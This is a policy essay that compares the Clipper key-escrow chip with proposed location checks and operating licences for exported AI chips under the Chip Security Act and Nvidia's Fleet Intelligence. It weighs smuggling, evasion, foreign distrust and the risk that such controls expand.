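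Nvidia also had a practical reason to make the tool compulsory. On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A smuggler who runs the chips is also their user and would decline an optional tracking tool, so a tool meant to stop smuggling cannot be entirely under the user's control.

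### Different lessons from the same chip

Eight months before Reber's post, CNAS used Clipper to support a very different conclusion. Its December 2024 paper recommends that the government fund research on hardware-enabled mechanisms and make it easier to export chips that contain them. The paper mentions Clipper three times as a design to avoid. Its preferred model is the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks, a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run.

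The CNAS paper's account of Clipper relies entirely on Gizmodo's 2023 article. CNAS writes that the chip had severe privacy and security vulnerabilities and was only "purportedly" meant to increase security. The privacy criticism is fair, but without the escrowed keys, a Clipper call was much harder to decrypt by brute force than a call encrypted with DES. CNAS also refers to a "checkered history" of mechanisms that governments imposed on hardware, although the government did not require private buyers to use Clipper.

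CNAS infers that well-designed mechanisms do not have to include secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. Better engineering could have fixed some of Clipper's faults, for example by using a longer checksum or limiting how long investigators could use a unit key. But it could not have made people trust the agencies that held the keys.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes Clipper more carefully, noting that agencies had to establish their authority before they could listen. It uses the chip as an example of how a government might build surveillance into hardware, and argues that designers can include protections against misuse. It also says that nobody knows how much chip controls would add to governments' existing digital surveillance.

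Critics of the Chip Security Act say it would create "Clipper Chip 2.0". The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that Clipper existed to let investigators read private communications, whereas a timed location check cannot reveal what a chip is computing. This is accurate and is the fund's best argument. The fund also points out that Clipper required new hardware while a location check could be a software update, but the software schemes that followed Clipper met many of the same objections.

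The fund is less accurate when it calls Clipper "a secret government program". The cipher was classified, but the White House announced the access feature along with the chip. The fund also says Clipper had a built-in backdoor, but the same page defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, which Clipper did not have. Reber's post is similarly inconsistent. He condemns "secret" backdoors but uses Clipper, whose access feature was public, as his example.

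The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) draws the broadest conclusion, saying in a post written 22 years after the Clipper announcement that the proposal was dead by 1996. This is a fair description of the chip's fate, but it leaves out the administration's later campaign for key recovery. The post is about encryption and does not discuss AI chips.

EFF concludes that backdoors in encryption are unnecessary, do not work and make people less safe. The claim that they are unnecessary was easier to defend in 2015, when encryption defeated few wiretaps, than ten years later. Clipper supports the claim that backdoors do not work, since users could defeat its access feature. The claim about safety depends more on the danger of storing many keys, and Clipper never became popular enough to test that danger.

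The CyberScoop article extends the argument from chips to AI systems. It opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let a federal cybersecurity agency order leading AI companies to install a way to slow or shut down their systems. The article also wrongly says that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch for chips. Neither the original bill nor the June 2026 amendment required one.

The article admits that the comparison with Clipper "has its limits". Clipper threatened the confidentiality of people's calls, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a system that people depend on. The article treats this difference as minor because both controls deliberately create a weakness. But the escrow agencies' keys could only decrypt calls, not switch off a telephone.

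## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Clipper's escrow agencies held keys that could reveal what people said on the telephone. Location verification reveals roughly where a chip is, and an operating licence determines whether the chip runs, so Clipper's history is relevant to each in a different way. The table compares the three systems, using timed checks under the Chip Security Act as the example of location verification.

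| | Clipper | Location verification | Operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exposes | The content of calls | A chip's identity and approximate location | The chip's ability to run |
| Secrets outsiders must hold | Both halves of every unit key, and the family key | None that can unlock or stop a chip | The issuer's signing key |
| Openness to inspection | Public access rules, but a classified cipher and access method | The method can be public, and part of Nvidia's tool is open source | The design could be public |
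| Evasion | Forge or withhold the LEAF, or use other encryption | Keep the chip offline, extract its key, or rent a chip in a permitted country | Disable the check, forge a licence, or deceive the issuer |
| Abuse by outsiders | Stolen keys could decrypt calls, including old recordings | Stolen records could show who has chips and where | Whoever controls the issuer could stop lawful users' chips |
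| Compulsion | Voluntary for private users | The Act would bind exporters, though Commerce could accept audits instead | None yet; Foster plans a bill for 2027 |
| Substitutes | Nearly free software | Chinese chips, mainly inside China | The same, with more reason to switch |
| Who pays | Buyers, and taxpayers for the escrow system | Mostly chipmakers and verifiers | Chipmakers, the issuer, and owners whose chips stop during an outage |
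| Repair of a flaw | New chips | A software update, but not for an extracted key | A firmware update, if the owner installs it |

### Keys, records and licences

The main technical argument against key escrow in the 1990s barely applies to location verification. Abelson and colleagues argued that most of the danger in key recovery came from what governments required, however the system was built. A third party had to keep a highly sensitive secret for years, have it ready at short notice and use it without telling the user. Clipper fit this description, but in a location check the verifier needs only the chip's public key, the owner can know about every check, and little harm follows if an investigator gets the result a day late.

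The comparison with key escrow holds in part for AI chip licences. The issuer must protect its signing key for years while using it every day, and an attacker would know to target it. But the issuer does not need to act in secret. A company finds out at once if its renewal fails, whereas a Clipper user would never have learned that somebody had copied the chip's unit key.

The possible harm is also different. Nobody can make a conversation secret again after a thief has decrypted it. A chip that stops for lack of a licence can start again when it gets one, although its owner may have lost days of work. A law firm would probably fear a decrypted conversation more, while a hospital that depends on a cloud service might fear a shutdown more. Clipper's history includes no such shutdowns, so it could easily make licences look safer than they are.

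The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems that use these chips. The CAIS Action Fund answers that recent chips already support attestation, so the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because a check that needs no new hardware still adds software to the owner's servers and creates records worth stealing. The size of the risk depends on the design. The program that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers only reads data from the chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An intruder could do more with a program that also sent commands to the chips.

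The fund also points out that operators already track each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. A rough location adds little to that. But operators collect power data to run their own machines, while location data would help the US government police them. A company in Malaysia might care more about who receives the data than about how much is collected.

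Nvidia's customers can inspect more of its system than Clipper's buyers could. Clipper's escrow depended partly on keeping the cipher secret, while location checks and licences need secret keys but not a secret method. The Fleet Intelligence program is open source, so customers can see what it collects, but they have to trust Nvidia once the data reaches the company's cloud service.

### Owners with a reason to cheat

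All three controls have to work inside hardware whose owner may want to defeat them. That motive is stronger for AI chips, because anyone who disliked Clipper could choose not to buy it, while a smuggler's customer wants the same chip that would carry the control.

Chinese buyers have plenty of demand for restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to these chips. The buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes planned investments as well as completed installations, so it is better evidence of what Chinese buyers want than of what they have received.

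NIST thought that breaking into a Clipper chip would cost $1 million to $4 million. Few people would spend that much to escape escrow on a $1,295 telephone, but a smuggler with thousands of AI chips might think it worthwhile, provided that the attack worked on all of them. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024, which implies a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At that price, the 2,400 chips would be worth $86 million to $120 million.

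A control on AI chips might be harder to defeat than Clipper's checksum. Blaze's forgery needed no laboratory, and once somebody had written the program, others could have installed it as a patch. A smuggler with 2,400 AI chips who extracts the private key from one still has to extract the keys from the other 2,399. But a flaw in the firmware that all the chips share could let one attack work on every chip, which would make the control about as weak as Clipper's checksum. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that existing features need significant hardening.

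Fleet Intelligence has a more immediate weakness. According to TecnoAndroid, it works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which appear in many of the Chinese projects that Reuters reviewed, are Hopper chips. Without attestation, the tool depends on software that runs on the customer's server and that a dishonest customer could alter. Nvidia may be able to fix this, since developers have demonstrated timed checks on the H100, but the company has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

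Evasion would do less damage to export enforcement than it did to Clipper. Investigators wanted to listen to particular suspects, and the most careful suspects were the most likely to escape. Export officials care mainly about the total number of chips that reach China. If a location check stopped half the smuggled chips, China would have less computing power even though the other half got through. The benefit could be smaller than this suggests, because the largest smuggling networks can best afford to defeat the check.

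### Who has to comply

Private buyers could ignore Clipper, and nearly all of them did. Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because the mechanism would come with every such chip, it couldn't fail for lack of voluntary adoption.

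The Act would also affect different people. Clipper was for Americans' own telephones, and American voters, companies and courts fought over the policy. The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so most of the burden would fall on foreign data centres, whose owners cannot vote in American elections. This may help explain why it has support from both parties. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the measure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs it, told reporters that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

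Companies still have political influence. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful campaign to keep the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before they went to China. A year later, congressional leaders approved the Chip Security Act and two other restrictions for the defence bill while Nvidia was dealing with the scandal over Jensen Huang. Industry pressure had helped end key recovery, but it was much less effective this time, at least in early December 2026.

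### Substitutes for American chips

Clipper competed with encryption software that cost almost nothing to copy. AI chips can't be downloaded, so a buyer who refuses an American one needs another manufacturer, and the main alternatives are Chinese.

Chinese suppliers are gaining ground quickly in China. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 per cent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, and had 28 per cent. Four other Chinese suppliers, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon, together held 19 per cent, which brought the five companies' combined share to about 47 per cent. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown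 AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers' share to grow much further.

The figures count chips rather than computing power, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. IDC also didn't specify which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled chips. Chinese customers did not choose freely between suppliers, either. Washington bars the most powerful Nvidia chips, while Beijing promotes domestic ones and makes companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Nvidia said in an August filing that it had sold China few H200 chips because the Chinese government restricts such purchases, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. The $3.2 billion of projects suggests that many buyers would still prefer American hardware if they could get it.

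Substitution also affects chip controls differently from key escrow. Someone who used PGP instead of Clipper got strong encryption and defeated the purpose of escrow. A Chinese company that buys Huawei chips instead of smuggled Nvidia ones may end up with less computing power, which is the purpose of the export controls. The drawback for the United States is that Huawei gains a customer and money to improve its chips.

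Losing lawful customers abroad would be a clearer failure, because the United States would lose the sale and any knowledge of where the computing power was. Those customers have few alternatives for now. Switching to another American chipmaker would not avoid an American export rule, and the CAIS Action Fund argues that China lacks the capacity to meet global demand. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes the European Union's attempt to build an independent industry. The EU has committed €43 billion to help raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but estimates suggest that it will reach only 11.7 per cent. Customers could have more alternatives later. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members of Congress to vote for the Chip Security Act, notes that the March version of the bill required the Commerce Department to compare foreign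 advanced chips with American ones every year.

The export rules that Congress imposed on satellites in 1998 are in some ways a better precedent than Clipper. Congress classed commercial communications satellites as munitions, under the same rules as missiles. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the measure, argues in Townhall that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. By then the Defense and State Departments had concluded that the restrictions were harming American industry and national security. Exporters could not opt out, so the satellite rules provide evidence about compulsion that Clipper cannot. They also show the danger of writing export controls into law, since the Clinton administration could relax its encryption rules in 1996 and 1999 without waiting for Congress. But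 the satellite rules restricted sales rather than adding a feature to the product, so they more closely resemble the AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill that would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tiahrt opposes both bills and cites Huawei's growth as a warning, but his figure covers sales inside China, so it does not show that a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would give up Nvidia over a location check.

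### Distrust abroad

In the 1990s foreign customers had good reason to avoid encryption whose keys American agencies held. A location check gives those agencies much less information, but some foreign distrust remains. China's regulator questioned Nvidia over location features before any law required them. Kellerman, who writes mainly about Europe's position, argues that the power to track and disable the world's most valuable chips would greatly strengthen the United States at everyone else's expense.

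He compares the problem to false rumours that the F-35, an American fighter aircraft flown by many allies, contains a secret kill switch. The aircraft does need constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, much of which the United States controls and could withhold. Buyers of AI chips could have the same worry about a supplier that can update the chips' software. Publishing the code of a location check would not remove that worry, because it is about what Washington might demand next.

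Foreign law could also be an obstacle. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) tells Commerce to clarify how the rules would work in countries with privacy laws or laws that restrict where companies keep data. It allows flexible arrangements where those laws require them, so its drafters evidently expected some conflict.

Buyers also appear willing to accept a great deal of inconvenience to get the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He was more worried about delay. He complained that the Commerce Department's November rule added another layer of compliance for honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks. He is one seller with a commercial interest, but his priorities are understandable when the alternative is having no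 chips.

The CAIS Action Fund goes further and argues that location checks would increase exports, because officials who cannot track chips have to restrict whole regions. This is plausible, and it would give foreign buyers a reason to want the feature. So far, though, those buyers have mostly seen new restrictions. The November rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Nvidia announced its wider tracking requirement two weeks later.

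### Adding to a control once it exists

Clipper began as a chip for telephones. By 1997 officials wanted key recovery in nearly all encryption, and the FBI's director suggested making it compulsory. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, has also spread beyond its original use, and more quickly. Martin reports that a May 2026 Nvidia blog post promoted it as a way to view a company's chips, monitor their health and check their integrity. Early that November, Nvidia made the tool a condition of partnership in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, noted then that nobody knew whether the rule would extend to other regions. By the end of the month, the rule covered every neocloud outside the United States.

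The limits of a location check create pressure to expand it. The check can't detect when a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, and ChinaTechNews expects Washington to pay more attention to who actually uses computing power. Officials could track this through paperwork and inspections, but they could also have chips report more about their users.

According to CNAS, technical progress also creates pressure to expand controls. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to produce a model with a given dangerous capability, so a rule has to cover more hardware to have the same effect. CNAS also lists other uses for hardware-enabled mechanisms, such as limiting how many chips can work together at high speed or reporting how much computing power a developer has used. It wants designs that protect privacy, and it does not present these features as extensions of a location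 check. But once every chip has a secure component, a government might want to use it for these purposes too.

Some proposals go beyond locating a chip to stopping it. Kellerman quotes a working paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes that a chip could automatically deactivate or limit itself when it moves to an unauthorised area. Foster's planned licensing bill would give regulators another way to achieve much the same result.

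Updates make such changes easier. The government could not repair Clipper's checksum or add functions in chips already sold. Manufacturers can update the firmware in AI chips, which lets them fix a flaw without replacing the hardware, but also lets them add a restriction that the buyer never agreed to. CNAS considers it an advantage that licensing could force owners to keep their chips updated, since that would deliver security fixes. But the licence issuer could also force owners to accept an update that collected more data. It could not force that update on a smuggler who had found a way around the licence check.

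None of this makes expansion inevitable. The Clinton administration tried to widen key escrow and failed, and no law required it. Congress narrowed the Chip Security Act while Nvidia was expanding its tool. Later versions dropped two features of the original House bill of May 2025: the duty to adopt further mechanisms that Commerce's study supported, and the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. FDD Action promoted the March version partly by arguing that its mechanisms would not affect how chips work. Anyone who predicts that location checks will turn into kill switches therefore has to explain who would order the change and under what law.

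### "Clipper failed, so chip mandates fail"

The argument from Clipper's failure works only if the causes of that failure would also affect a chip mandate. Some clearly would not. Clipper relied on voluntary adoption and had to compete with nearly free software, while a mandate would be compulsory and AI chips have no free equivalent.

The comparison is also weak on cost. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $16 million a year to run, for a product that sold at most 15,000 units. IAPS's highest estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. Split among the 100,000 processors that Fleet Intelligence already covers, that would be $125 a year per chip, or about a third of one per cent of the chip's price. Licences could cost much more, because they may need new hardware and an outage could leave expensive chips idle.

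Other causes of Clipper's failure carry over to AI chips. Owners would still try to evade the control, and some foreign buyers would still distrust it. These problems could make a mandate ineffective or costly, but the experience of the 1990s does not show that they must. Clipper had so few users that its resistance to evasion and key theft was never properly tested.

Clipper also failed in more than one sense. It sold poorly, a determined user could defeat its access feature, and the government later gave up the wider policy. A chip mandate could succeed commercially, because every exported chip complied, and still fail to stop smuggling.

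The 1990s limit on exporting encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was binding on American technology companies, and it is closer to the Chip Security Act than Clipper is. Companies obeyed it, and Microsoft even shipped the weak version to its American customers by default. The rule lasted for years, left many people with poorer security, and gave way after companies warned that they were losing business abroad. This history suggests that manufacturers would comply with a mandate, that the side effects could reach customers under no suspicion, and that the rule would last only while foreign alternatives remained weak. It offers less guidance about smugglers, who have already decided to break the law.

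### "Location checks are not backdoors, so Clipper is irrelevant"

The CAIS Action Fund comes close to this argument when it rejects the label "Clipper Chip 2.0". The claim that a timed location check is not a backdoor is right under both the narrow and the broad definitions of the word. The check is not secret, and it does not bypass the chip's protections, because the chip signs its reply through a channel built for that purpose.

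But the fund defines a backdoor as hidden and undocumented access. That definition also excludes Clipper, so it cannot explain why one system is acceptable and the other was not. The two systems differ in what they expose, which is a much better explanation.

Clipper's history is relevant even to controls that are not backdoors. Blaze's attack succeeded because the chip had to enforce a rule against its own user and could not check enough to enforce it. Foreign buyers were wary because the feature served another country's government. Both problems can arise with a control that is fully documented and reveals only a chip's location.

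The fund also assumes that the chip's owner would control the location software. That control would leave an honest owner with little to fear from the software, but it would also let a smuggler switch it off. The system could then catch the smuggler only if someone else noticed that the software had stopped reporting and had the power to act. The more power that person has, the less reassuring the owner's control is.

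The argument also does not cover licences. A licensing system could have a published design, an expiry date disclosed to every buyer and no backdoor in the fund's sense, yet its issuer could still stop a lawful owner's chips by refusing to renew the licence. A government that asked only whether a control was a backdoor would approve both the licence and the location check.
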